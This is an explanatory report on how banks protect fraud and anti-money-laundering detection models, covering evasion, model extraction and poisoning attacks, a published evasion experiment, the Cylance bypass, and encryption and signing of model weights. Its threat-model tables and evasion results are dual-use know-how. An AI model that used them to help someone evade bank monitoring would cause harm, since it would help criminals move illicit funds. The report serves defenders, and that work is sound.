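# Securing the weights of fraud-detection models and adversarially testing anti-money-laundering models in banks

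## How banks use models to detect fraud and money laundering

Banks screen payments and customers for crime using both fixed rules and statistical models trained on past cases. This is called transaction monitoring. Software scores each payment or customer, and human investigators look into those with the highest scores. Banks do this to stop fraud and to meet their legal duties on money laundering. A criminal who can copy a detection model, or work out what it misses, can move money with less risk, so a bank has reason to encrypt its model files and to test its models by attacking them before anyone else does.

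In banking, AML means anti-money laundering. Computer scientists use the same abbreviation for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models, and both meanings appear in research on this subject.

### Fraud, laundering and the labels they leave

Fraud takes money from a victim, who can report it. A cardholder notices a payment they never made and complains, usually within days, and the bank marks the payment as fraudulent. Money laundering, the handling of criminal proceeds so that they pass for legitimate funds, produces no such complaint, because the money already belongs to the criminal and everyone involved in the payment may be content with it. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) observe in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that laundering can therefore go undetected longer than card or wire fraud. The offence is also broad, because under the recommendations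 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body behind the international anti-money-laundering framework, practically any dealing with criminal proceeds counts as laundering from a bank's point of view, however simple the transaction.

Most detection models are supervised, meaning that they learn from past examples labelled illicit or legitimate. Fraud labels come from victims and are mostly right, though some arrive late. Laundering labels come from bank staff, who decide which cases look suspicious enough to report, and the authorities generally give banks little feedback on those reports. An AML model therefore learns to predict what staff would report, which is an imperfect proxy for actual laundering. A launderer whom nobody noticed is labelled legitimate in the training data, so the model learns to treat similar behaviour as legitimate.

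Unsupervised methods avoid the problem by searching for unusual behaviour without labels. But Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies using these methods to flag suspicious behaviour often include little evaluation of performance, since there are few known answers to check the results against.

### How widely banks use such models

The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, but that figure covers everything from credit scoring to meeting minutes, and the factsheet gives no separate share for fraud detection or anti-money laundering (AML). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives more specific figures from a survey of banks and financial technology firms. It found that 57% of firms were piloting or using AI for fraud detection,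 with 28% in pilot or development and 29% in full deployment. For AML and customer identity checks together, the total was 52% of firms, and 24% of all firms had reached full deployment.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them, and ten used AI to detect fraud (*AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). The ECB put those ten at about 26% of the large banks with such systems in production, which implies roughly 38 banks in all. The systems used well-established techniques and sent alerts to investigators in real time. Most were built in-house, but they often ran on a cloud provider's machines. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its blind spots therefore stay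 the same until the bank releases a new version.

No bank in the workshops used generative AI for fraud detection. The EBA, however, lists detecting and notifying suspicious activity among the most common consumer-facing uses of general-purpose and agentic AI. The two findings are compatible if the newer systems mainly handle contact with customers while older kinds of model do the scoring, though neither the EBA nor Singh and colleagues say so. Both sets of observations date from 2025. Singh and colleagues also warn that thirteen self-reporting banks are a weak basis for generalising.

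### From payment to report

Suppose a small company sends €4,000 to a new recipient abroad late on a Tuesday night. The raw record contains an amount, a currency, a time, a payment format and two account numbers. A bank can tell very little from this record alone, because the same payment may be routine for one customer and unusual for another.

The bank's software therefore turns the record into features, the numbers a model takes as input. Many are aggregates over a time window, such as how many payments the account made in the past day, how much it sent in the past month, and how €4,000 compares with its average over the past quarter. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that fraud detection usually works on aggregated features like these, which depend on how the customer has used the account. AML models use similar inputs.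 *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 numbers to describe each account in a synthetic dataset, including how many payments went in and out, the mean and spread of the amounts, and the type of owner. Another 11 numbers describe each payment, including its hour, its format and whether the currency changed.

Rules and a model then both examine the features. A rule might raise an alert whenever a month's transfers exceed a set limit for that type of customer. The model computes a score F(x), which estimates the probability that a payment with features x deserves reporting, and the system raises an alert if F(x) is at or above a threshold ε. A bank can score an account or a whole client in the same way. This often works better for detecting laundering, since it can be hard to tell from one transaction whether anything is wrong.

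Banks usually check for fraud earlier than they check for money laundering. A fraud score is most useful while the bank can still hold the payment. Laundering patterns may take weeks to form, and AML monitoring commonly runs after the payments have gone through.

An investigator reads the alert, the account history and what the bank knows about the customer, then dismisses the case or escalates it. If suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit.

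Banks may not disclose information about AML alarms, as Jensen and Iosifidis note, and telling a customer about a SAR is known as tipping off. A suspect who learned of the report could empty the account or destroy evidence. If a customer asks why a transfer is delayed, an employee cannot give a SAR as the reason. Fraud teams have no such restriction with a victim, and often phone the customer to ask whether a payment is genuine.

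### The models and their weights

What a thief would find in a model file depends on the kind of model.

| Model family | How it reaches a score | What its weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Experts write if-then conditions | No learned weights; the limits that experts chose do the same job |
| Logistic regression | Multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability | One coefficient per feature, plus a constant |
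| Tree ensembles | Send each case through many small flowcharts and combine the results | The split points in the flowcharts and the values at their ends (leaves) |
| Sequence networks | Process a customer's payments in order, carrying a running summary forward | Matrices that blend each new payment into the summary |
| Graph neural networks | Combine an account's features with those of the accounts it deals with | Matrices that transform and mix the features of neighbouring accounts |

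Logistic regression is the easiest model to follow by hand. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of the payment's features to get z, then converts z into the probability e^z / (1 + e^z). In an invented example, the constant is −6 and the coefficients are 1.5 for a new recipient and 2 for an unusually large amount. A payment with neither feature has z = −6 and a score of about 0.25%. With both, z rises to −2.5 and the score to about 7.6%. Anyone who has those three numbers can calculate how much each feature raises the score.

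Tree ensembles dominate current practice. In a random forest, each split considers only a random subset of the features, and the model combines the trees' votes. Gradient boosting, the ECB's example of a technique banks use against fraud, builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the ECB's sample, banks commonly used decision-tree models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, but used neural networks mainly for fraud detection.

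A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a small network that Brazilian researchers used to search 819,990 export firms for outliers. Its layers have 18, 6, 3, 6 and 18 units, with only 252 connection weights between them. The network compresses each firm's data in the narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, and firms whose data it reconstructs badly count as unusual. The method flagged 20 firms as high-risk.

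Graph neural networks suit laundering detection in principle, because many schemes show up only in the pattern of payments among several accounts. Shahbazi and colleagues tested them on synthetic laundering data from IBM. Their best graph network scored 64.85% on PR-AUC, a measure of detection quality explained below, while XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, scored 38.46% with the same features. A plainer graph network of the same depth and width scored only about 34%. The gain came largely from particular design choices, such as passing information along payments in both directions, so a bank that replaces its tree-based model with a graph network should not count on an improvement. The test also used simulated accounts, so it does not establish how the models would perform on real ones.

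How a bank treats a payment depends on more than the model's weights. The code that computes the features determines what the model receives, and a small change in a time window can alter every score. Thresholds determine which scores trigger alerts, and a criminal who learns a threshold can try to stay below it. Watchlists of named people and companies can trigger an alert regardless of the score. Banks also often use customer risk ratings to decide how frequently to recheck a client's details.

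### Measuring detection when crime is rare

Illicit payments are rare, making up 5,177 of the 5,078,345 payments (0.10%) in the IBM data. A model that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of those payments but would catch none of the illicit ones, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects them.

Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments in a day, of which 100 are illicit. Its investigators can review 500 alerts, so the bank sets the alert threshold to flag the 500 highest-scoring payments. If 60 of those are illicit, precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 60/500, or 12%. Recall, the share of illicit payments caught, is 60/100, or 60%. The other 440 alerts flag legitimate payments. They are only 0.44% of all legitimate payments but 88% of the alerts investigators review. Real systems can do worse. Jensen and Iosifidis cite an older estimate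 that over 98% of AML alarms can be false.

Lowering the threshold catches more crime but usually reduces precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect model scores 1. A random ordering scores roughly the share of illicit cases, here 0.001 (0.1%), far below the graph network's 64.85%. But PR-AUC also includes performance at thresholds that would produce far more alerts than anyone could read. For a bank with a fixed staff, recall at alert capacity, 60% in this example, is more useful.

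Counting payments can also mislead, since missing one large transfer may cost more than missing fifty small ones. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) recommends that banks measure how many fraudulent dollars a model flags, separately for each payment system. It also notes that fraud teams can investigate only a limited number of payments before the money goes out.

Recall is hard to measure in AML because calculating it requires knowing how many illicit payments there were, and a bank knows only about those it found. Synthetic data appeal to researchers in large part because they come with complete labels.

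### Ways to attack a model

In an evasion attack, criminals change their behaviour so that a fixed model fails to flag it. The practice is older than machine learning. US banks must report currency transactions above $10,000, so some launderers split large sums into smaller transactions. The evasion rate is the share of illicit or attack transactions that the detector does not flag, which is initially 40% in the example above. If half of the 60 detected criminals adapted and legitimate payments replaced them in the top 500, the evasion rate would rise to 70% and precision would fall to 6%. Investigators could not detect this change from the number of alerts, which would remain at 500 a day.

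Model extraction means rebuilding a model from its outputs without taking the file. An attacker observes how the model responds to many inputs, trains a surrogate model to behave similarly, and practices attacks on it. Lunghi and colleagues explain that attacks that work on the surrogate often work on the original too. Card fraudsters can collect many outputs because they see within seconds whether a transaction was declined. AML alerts are confidential, so launderers have to guess from indirect signs whether they triggered one.

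Poisoning corrupts the data a bank will use to train its next model. Lunghi and colleagues consider it less dangerous than evasion in payment fraud, because outsiders normally can't reach the training set and would have to inject an enormous number of transactions to change the result. The second reason is weaker for AML because there are few confirmed cases, so a handful of wrong labels makes up a larger share of the examples of crime the model learns from.

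How much an attacker can do also depends on what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and weights, and can calculate which changes would lower a score. A black-box attacker can only observe the model from outside. Lunghi and colleagues point out that many realistic cases fall between the two, which researchers call grey-box. For example, an attacker may know the type of model but not its weights, or may have seen part of the training data. A thief who has the weights but not the feature code or the threshold is also a grey-box attacker.

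## What an attacker gains from a stolen detection model

A criminal who steals a detection model can test invented payments on the copy and see which ones score low before risking real money. The weights are of little use, though, without the code that turns payments into features. Stealing the model also gains the criminal less if they could have evaded it anyway. In the most complete experiment on this question, which concerns payment fraud, attackers with no inside knowledge got past some detectors almost every time.

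### A threat model to fill in

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they could obtain and what they could do with it. For a detection model, the items that matter are the weights, the code that computes the features, the alert thresholds, the training data, and the payment history of the accounts the attacker means to use. The table gives starting assumptions for a bank that builds its models in-house. Each bank should replace them with findings from its own access records.

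| Who | Weights | Feature code | Thresholds | Training data | Customer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider on the model team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, in extracts |
| Investigator or branch employee | No | No | Partly, from seeing which cases raise alerts | A few cases | Yes, for customers they can look up |
| Intruder in the bank's network | If they reach the model store | If they reach the code repository | If they reach the alert system | If they reach the data warehouse | If they reach account systems |
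| Vendor employee | If the vendor builds or hosts the model | If the vendor wrote it | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Organised launderer with no inside help | No | No | By guesswork | No | Own accounts only |

The last row changes if the launderer bribes someone from one of the other rows, so a bank should fill that row in again for a launderer with one helper in each role.

Insiders already have access that outside attackers must gain. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-financial-crime staff, warns that they can manipulate code, create backdoors or take data out. But a dishonest employee may not need the model at all. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a blog on banking law, points out that a frontline employee who knowingly gets round controls can defeat even a well-designed compliance programme, for example by opening accounts in a branch when the supposed customer is not there.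 It recommends mapping insider scenarios explicitly, and some of those will not involve models.

Intruders often come in through a supplier. Pape (2026) reports in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* that attackers suspected of using AI entered Korean banks indirectly, and that the apparent failures were ordinary security lapses. The volume of attempts is also growing. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes a group that used AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The intruder row should cover attackers who start at a small partner's website as well as those who attack the bank directly.

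The five items are worth very different amounts, alone and together.

| Item | What it buys | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact score for any set of features | A way to turn a planned payment into features |
| Feature code | Knowledge of what the bank measures, and over what periods | Any scores, unless they train a surrogate |
| Thresholds | The point at which a score or an amount raises an alert | A way to compute the score, though for a simple rule the limit is the whole secret |
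| Training data | Material for a surrogate, and details of real customers | The bank's own features and weights |
| Customer history | Realistic values for features that aggregate past payments | Any knowledge of the model |

An attacker who has the model's weights, feature code and transaction history can calculate exactly how the model would score a planned transaction. If they also have the threshold, they know how low the score has to be and can avoid unnecessary caution. Where a bank relies on fixed rules, a leaked threshold can be more useful to an attacker than a leaked model. The section on fixing weaknesses discusses a Danish test for signs of such a leak.

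A fraudster needs to know a victim's past payments, and may have to infect the victim's phone or computer to see them, whereas a launderer already knows the history of their own accounts. But launderers don't know what the people they pay have been doing, so features that draw on a wider network of accounts are harder for them to reproduce.

### Rehearsing without losing accounts

Without a copy of the model, a fraudster has to experiment on the live system. In the crude version that Lunghi and colleagues described in 2023, the fraudster compromises a number of cards, makes many payments, and learns from the results which kinds of transaction look genuine. The bank blocks some of the cards along the way. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated attack that learns from live card decisions, and stresses that a fraudster has a limited supply of cards and that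 every trial is also a real fraud attempt. In most research on attacks against image classifiers, by contrast, the attacker can query the model as often as they like before attempting the real attack.

The invented bank from the previous section missed 40% of illicit payments. A fraudster who tried 50 payment variations there would trigger about 30 alerts and could lose 30 cards or accounts while learning what gets through. With a copy of the model, they could score the same 50 variations, or 50,000, on their own laptop without losing any cards or accounts, and the bank would not see the tests.

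Launderers should gain even more than fraudsters from a stolen copy, because AML alerts are confidential and launderers can learn little by testing the live system. An account may stay open for months while the bank reports on it, so a launderer might conclude that a method works when investigators are already reading about it. With a copy, the launderer could check whether the model flags the method. This is an inference from how fraud and AML systems work. The experiment described below tested only fraud detection.

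Even with an exact copy of the model, an attacker cannot be sure which payments the bank will catch. If the bank sends its 500 highest-scoring payments to investigators each day, the cut-off score depends on that day's other payments, which the attacker cannot see. The bank's rules and watchlists also still apply, and an employee may notice that a customer's story makes no sense.

### Tampering, and leaks about customers

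Stealing a model requires only read access to its file, but someone who also has write access can change what the bank detects. In the previous section's logistic regression example, an unusually large payment to a new recipient scored about 7.6%. If an insider set the coefficient for large amounts to zero, the score would fall to about 1.1%, moving such payments far down the queue. At a bank with a fixed number of daily alerts, the total would stay the same, so it would not reveal the change.

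An attacker with access to training data can tamper more slowly, by altering the data used to train the next model. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes a 2020 security lapse at the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A misconfigured code repository let any user register an account, and an outside researcher reached production credentials and the keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE assessed that a malicious person with access to the training data could have caused the deployed model to misclassify whatever they chose.

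A stolen model can also expose the people in its training data. In *SAFE-AI* (2025), a MITRE framework for securing systems that use AI, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues argue that if a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the model now contains that information and protect the file accordingly. A bank should therefore not copy a model trained on real customers' data into a test system with weaker controls.

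How much a stolen model reveals about individual customers depends on the type of model. A logistic regression with a handful of coefficients reveals almost nothing about any one person. A deep decision tree may have a leaf that only one training case reached, and someone who already knew that customer's figures could follow the splits and read off the label. In an AML model the label is often the most sensitive part, because it may record that staff found the customer suspicious enough to report. Requiring a minimum number of cases per leaf reduces this risk. Lunghi and colleagues' example of leakage is a language model that memorises rare strings of text, so it does not show how much a payment model would reveal.

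### An experiment with four levels of knowledge

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) measured how much an attacker's knowledge affects the outcome of an attack. The study used two anonymised sets of real online transfers from one banking group. The older set covers January 2012 to August 2013 and has 548,833 transactions by 53,243 users, and the newer covers October 2014 to February 2015 and has 470,801 transactions by 58,481 users. Both contained only legitimate payments, so the researchers worked with bank experts to write synthetic frauds that imitated phishing and banking malware, and added them at a rate of about 1%. The study is about theft from customers' accounts, and its data are now more than ten years old.

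The team trained six detectors on the newer data and attacked them in its final month, February 2015. Four were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. The fifth, the active learning detector, combined a search for unusual payments with a random forest that learned from analysts' feedback. The sixth was Banksealer, which the bank itself used. Each detector flagged the highest-scoring 1% of transactions, the share the team assumed analysts could inspect.

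The simulated attacker controlled a victim's account and had a surrogate model, which the researchers called the Oracle. The attacker generated candidate payments, scored them with the Oracle and submitted only those it classed as legitimate. The four levels of knowledge were:

- black-box, with the older dataset and one month of the victim's payments, but no knowledge of the detector
- black-box with data, with the bank's own training data but still no knowledge of the detector
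- grey-box, with knowledge of how the detector computed its features, but only the older data
- white-box, with the training data, features, algorithm and trained parameters

There were also three scenarios, ranging from many moderate transfers to a few large ones. These are the results for the first scenario, in which the attacker hoped to steal €4 million in total.

| Detector | Evasion, black-box | Evasion, black-box with data | Evasion, grey-box | Attacks detected, black-box | Share of planned payments the white-box attacker submitted |
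|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | 57% | 65% | 93% | 39.3% |
| Neural network | 85% | 89% | 88% | 44% | 68.3% |
| XGBoost | 80% | 76% | 84% | 69% | 59.4% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Active learning | 54% | 45% | 64% | 100% | 30.2% |
| Banksealer | 95% | 94% | Not tested | 6% | 97.3% |

In this scenario, black-box attackers evaded detection 54% to 100% of the time. Access to the bank's own training data did not clearly help them, since evasion fell slightly against five detectors and rose against one. Knowing the features helped slightly here but had mixed results in the second scenario, where evasion against the random forest dropped from 60% to 52%. White-box attackers evaded every detector 100% of the time in all three scenarios.

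The evasion rate is the share of individual payments that pass, while detection is measured per attack, which includes all the payments from one victim's account. A black-box attacker got 63% of payments past the random forest but was still detected in 93% of attacks. The attacker submitted about 12 payments per victim. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, all 12 would pass less than 1% of the time. In fact, every payment passed in 7% of attacks, so the outcomes were not fully independent, but a long run of payments was still very likely to trigger at least one alert.

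In the white-box test, the attacker's Oracle was an exact copy of the detector, and they submitted only the payments it passed. This design came close to guaranteeing 100% evasion, as long as they stayed clear of the threshold. The last column of the table is more informative because it shows how much each detector restricted an attacker who made no mistakes. The attacker could go ahead with nearly every planned payment against logistic regression, but had to give up about 60% of them against the random forest.

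Perfect evasion did not always bring in more money either. In the first scenario, attackers with full knowledge of the random forest stole about €1.58 million, compared with €651,000 for black-box attackers. With fewer, larger transfers, full knowledge reduced the theft from €8.08 million to €7.70 million against the random forest and from €11.7 million to €5.3 million against Banksealer, because the attacker held back so many payments. Black-box attackers stole more in those cases but were often caught.

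A bank cannot use these figures to put a value on its weights, because Carminati and colleagues did not test the weights separately. Their white-box attackers received the training data, features, algorithm and weights together. An attacker with the first three could train a close substitute for the model. The weights and the feature code would be enough to compute exact scores without the training data. An experiment could isolate the effect of the weights by giving two attackers the feature code and customer history, but only one of them the trained model.

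The two black-box attackers are also hard to compare directly, because their Oracles used different data and different settings, with 200 trees of up to 14 levels in one and 500 trees of up to 8 levels in the other. Both datasets came from the same bank, and bank experts invented the fraud in them. The researchers acknowledge that, because their data was limited, their results may understate how well real banks' detectors work.

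### Whether secrecy protects a model

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy has the machine, as long as the key is secret. On this view, a bank should test its detector as if criminals had a copy of the model.

Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argues that AI has strengthened this case. His security firm studied five commercial anti-malware products and found that language models cut the time needed to reverse engineer them from weeks to days. He calls protection that depends on hidden logic "temporary friction". These products run on customers' own machines, where an attacker can examine them freely. A bank's model normally runs on a server that customers can't access, so an outsider has much less for AI to analyze unless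 someone steals the file. If that happened, the same tools would help the thief understand the model.

In the FRAUD-RLA paper, Lunghi and colleagues accept the general principle but doubt that it fits card fraud. They say a skilled attacker might obtain any secret by deceiving employees, but that this is unlikely to happen often enough to threaten the whole system. They therefore assume that fraudsters may know how the bank builds its features but not the weights, "which change over time". MITRE also treats secrecy as useful. In its list of defences, it recommends access controls to keep attackers from gaining white-box knowledge, and limits on published technical detail to make an accurate surrogate harder to build.

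Much of the disagreement is about whether weights resemble a cryptographic key. A bank can replace a stolen key with an unrelated one, but a retrained model learns from much the same customers and crimes as the stolen model and may well share its blind spots. If attacks transfer easily from one model to another, secrecy and retraining both protect the bank less than they appear to.

Retraining a detector would take away the certainty of an exact copy, but Carminati and colleagues' results offer rough evidence that it would not make the stolen file worthless. Their black-box attacker's Oracle used different features and learned from data that ended 14 months before the detectors' training data began, yet the attacker still achieved 54% to 100% evasion in the first scenario. A thief whose copy was one release out of date would presumably do at least as well. However, the attacker had fresh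 account histories, and the old and new data came from the same bank, so transfer between two different banks could be weaker.

Other attacks in the same paper transferred poorly. The researchers used a neural network's gradients to alter the features of known frauds to make the network misclassify them, then tested the altered frauds on a random forest with the same training data and features. One method evaded the network 99.3% of the time and the forest 16.1% of the time. A second had rates of 98.2% and 16.1%, and a third had rates of 12% and 9.3%. These attacks changed aggregated features directly, sometimes to combinations that no real series of payments could produce, so they represent an attacker who can insert records inside the bank.

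The two sets of results are consistent with each other if there are two ways to get past a detector. Payments that resemble a customer's normal behaviour will tend to pass many models, so an attacker can find them with a rough surrogate. An exact copy matters more for finding payments that exploit a quirk in one model's decision boundary, because those payments may fail against another model. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

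Secrecy seems most valuable to a bank that already has a strong detector. The random forest caught 96.2% of the synthetic fraud before any attack. In the first scenario, it detected 93% of black-box attacks but no white-box attacks, so stealing the model would let an attacker avoid near-certain detection. The logistic regression caught only 46.2% of fraud before the attacks and none of the black-box attacks in that scenario, so a thief would have gained little from stealing it. Banksealer initially caught 11.5%, partly because the researchers kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious. A bank with a detector that weak should improve it before spending much on keeping it secret.

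A bank with a good detector can act on both positions. It can encrypt the model and limit access to it, which makes attacks riskier and more expensive, and still measure what would happen if the model leaked. After a suspected theft, the bank should collect payments that evade the old model and check how many also evade the replacement. If most of them do, retraining has not solved the problem, and the bank needs new features or new examples.

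### What happened when researchers studied a security product's model

The best-known case involves Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that, after analysing the product's engine and model, they could make it classify malicious files as harmless. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, their method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs from May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

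BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and adds that finding a bypass would take little effort at either rate.

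Cylance sent out a fix within three days. The fix added controls against tampering with features, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published bypass but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow others. It advised makers of such products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. The case shows that a weakness found by studying one copy can affect every customer, which is also a concern for banks that buy the same detection model from one vendor.

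In another case in MITRE's catalogue, researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter without stealing the original, then used what they learned from it to get malicious emails past the real filter. Berkeley researchers similarly imitated commercial translation services, and errors they engineered on a replica also worked on Google Translate and Systran. All three cases are demonstrations by researchers, and those who built imitations could see far more of their targets' outputs than a launderer sees of an AML system's.

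### Known thefts from financial firms

No one is publicly known to have stolen a bank's fraud or AML model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a bank may not notice a theft that leaves the original file in place, and a bank that did notice would have little reason to announce it.

The nearest recent case is an accidental exposure at Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses. In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files open to the internet. According to Fortune (2026), the files showed that Persona compared faces against watchlists and screened people against lists of politically exposed persons, such as officials and their relatives, and the researchers counted 269 distinct checks. *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's own account, says that the files were front-end source code on a non-production site and that no customer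 data or back-end systems were affected. Outsiders therefore learned something about what the company checks, which is closer to a leak of feature names than to a leak of weights.

Prosecutors have brought several cases over trading code. The US Justice Department accused a software engineer of hiding his employer's trading source code in ordinary personal documents to get it out. Dark Reading's *Computer Engineer Charged with Theft of Proprietary Computer Code* reports that an engineer allegedly took more than three million files, including code for trading models, after installing a program that reached the network's encryption keys. Encryption likewise would not protect a bank's detection models from people who can get to the keys. Investment Executive's *Quant trader accused of stealing code* describes a trader who allegedly used code that had cost his employer over US$1 billion to start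 a competing firm.

A criminal can use a stolen fraud-detection model to find fraudulent payments that the bank would miss, though the model becomes less valuable as the bank corrects those mistakes. It only scores payments like those of one bank's customers, so it has no use comparable to that of trading code, which earns money for whoever runs it. The weights of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, would likewise let a thief use its abilities without paying to train it. Researchers at Brown University sought the same benefit legitimately in 2019, when they replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 while the company was still withholding the full version.

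Detection models are also much smaller than frontier models. A frontier model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a company can try to stop a theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. The 252 connection weights in the Brazilian export network described earlier would fit in about one kilobyte. Even a large tree ensemble is usually small enough to send as an email attachment, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop its theft.

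## Encrypting a model in storage, in transit and in memory

Encrypting a detection model takes a fraction of a second. Most of the work is finding every copy and controlling who can get the key. The bank should protect the feature code and thresholds along with the weights. A scoring server has to decrypt the model to use it, so the bank must also decide whether to protect the server's memory. Memory protection costs more, and researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that provides it. None of these measures stops an attacker from learning about the model from its decisions, which the next section covers.

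### Where the model lies unencrypted

A data scientist usually trains a model in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and saves the model to a registry, which stores successive versions. Software then tests the chosen version and copies it to the scoring servers. Backup systems copy most of the machines involved every night.

| Place | What someone could read there | What the bank can do |
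|---|---|---|
| Notebook or training server | Weights, feature code and often extracts of customer data | Train on a controlled server and delete working copies |
| Model registry | Every past version, including close relatives of the live model | Encrypt each version under its own key |
| Code repository | Feature code, and sometimes thresholds or passwords that someone typed in | Limit read access and keep thresholds and keys elsewhere |
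| Alert system settings | Thresholds and rule limits | Log every read and change |
| Vendor delivery | The whole model, if it arrives by email or in a shared folder | Accept only encrypted, signed packages |
| Test server | The whole model, often under weaker controls | Apply live controls, or test with a model trained on synthetic data |
| Backups | Whatever the original machine held unencrypted | Encrypt files before the backup runs and store the keys separately |
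| Scoring server's disk | Temporary files and crash dumps, which are copies of memory saved after a failure | Turn off dumps or encrypt them |
| Scoring server's memory | The model in use | Limit administrator access and consider trusted hardware |

Full-disk encryption protects a disk that someone removes from the building, but a running server decrypts files for any user with permission to read them. An intruder with an administrator's password would get the model in readable form.

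RAND (2024), a US research organisation, wrote the most detailed public guidance on protecting weights for developers of frontier AI models. It sets out five security levels, each meant to resist more capable attackers than the last. The second level suits most banks as a starting point. It requires a company to keep weights only on servers, encrypt them with keys of at least 256 bits, hold those keys in a key management system and record every sensitive access in a log that nobody can edit. The company must also either prevent uncontrolled copies or search its network for them regularly. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can undo good security everywhere else.

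A bank can search for copies of a model by computing a hash of its file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and looking for the same hash on other machines. This misses copies saved in another format, so the bank also needs an inventory of what should exist. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by Sotiropoulos for the UK government, describes a "machine learning bill of materials" that lists models, datasets, parameters and training settings. In one of the guide's scenarios, a company takes an openly available classification model and trains it further to detect fraud. Encryption protects less in that case, because an attacker can download the original model and lacks only what the extra training changed.

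### Envelope encryption, step by step

Envelope encryption gives each version of a model its own data key, so anyone who obtains one data key can read only that version. A second key, the key-encrypting key, encrypts the data keys and stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Cloud providers offer the same arrangement as a service.

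1. The release software packages the weights, feature code and thresholds and obtains a new random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the package with AES-GCM, a standard method of authenticated encryption. AES-GCM also produces a 16-byte tag, which will no longer match if anyone without the key alters the file. The software includes the model's name, version and intended server group in the calculation, so that nobody can pass off one encrypted model as another.
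3. The HSM encrypts the data key with the key-encrypting key. The software stores the result beside the encrypted package and erases the readable data key.
4. When a scoring server starts, it proves its identity to the HSM, usually with a certificate, and sends the encrypted data key.
5. The HSM checks that this server may load this model, decrypts the data key, returns it over an encrypted connection and logs the request.
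6. The server decrypts the package in memory, checks the tag and erases the data key.

AES-GCM uses a number called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. A repeat can reveal information about the files and let an attacker forge authentication tags. Using a new data key for each release makes this mistake much less likely.

Decryption adds almost no delay. A server that decrypts 1 GB per second decrypts a 50 MB model in 0.05 seconds, and it does so only at startup. Four scoring servers that each restart once a week spend a total of 0.2 seconds a week on decryption.

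The same four servers should make about four key requests a week, so the log is easy to read. A fifth request, or one from an unfamiliar machine, is worth a phone call to check. One extra request would be much harder to notice at a large language model company with thousands of servers.

Envelope encryption also makes it easy to rotate, or replace, the key-encrypting key. If a bank stores 200 model versions of 50 MB each, the HSM re-encrypts only the 200 data keys (6,400 bytes), and the 10 GB of models stays as it is. Rotation doesn't protect a model that someone has already decrypted, and a thief who took both an old backup and the old key-encrypting key could still read that backup.

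If the HSM fails, a scoring server that restarts cannot load its model, and payments either wait or go through without a score. The bank therefore needs a second HSM at another site and a recovery copy of the key, split between several employees. RAND's highest security level, however, bars any alternative means of recovering a key. That may suit a developer that would rather lose access to a model than let it leak, but a bank has to keep monitoring payments after a fire or a hardware fault.

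### Why the bank also signs the model

The AES-GCM tag detects tampering by people who don't have the data key. But every server that can decrypt the model receives that key, and anyone who controls one of those servers could use it to encrypt a different model with a valid tag. An insider with the key could set a coefficient to zero, as in the previous section's example, and encryption would not reveal the change.

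A digital signature lets scoring servers detect changes to a model. The person who approves the model signs a hash of the package with a private key held in a hardware security module (HSM). Scoring servers have only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If an insider changes a single coefficient, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

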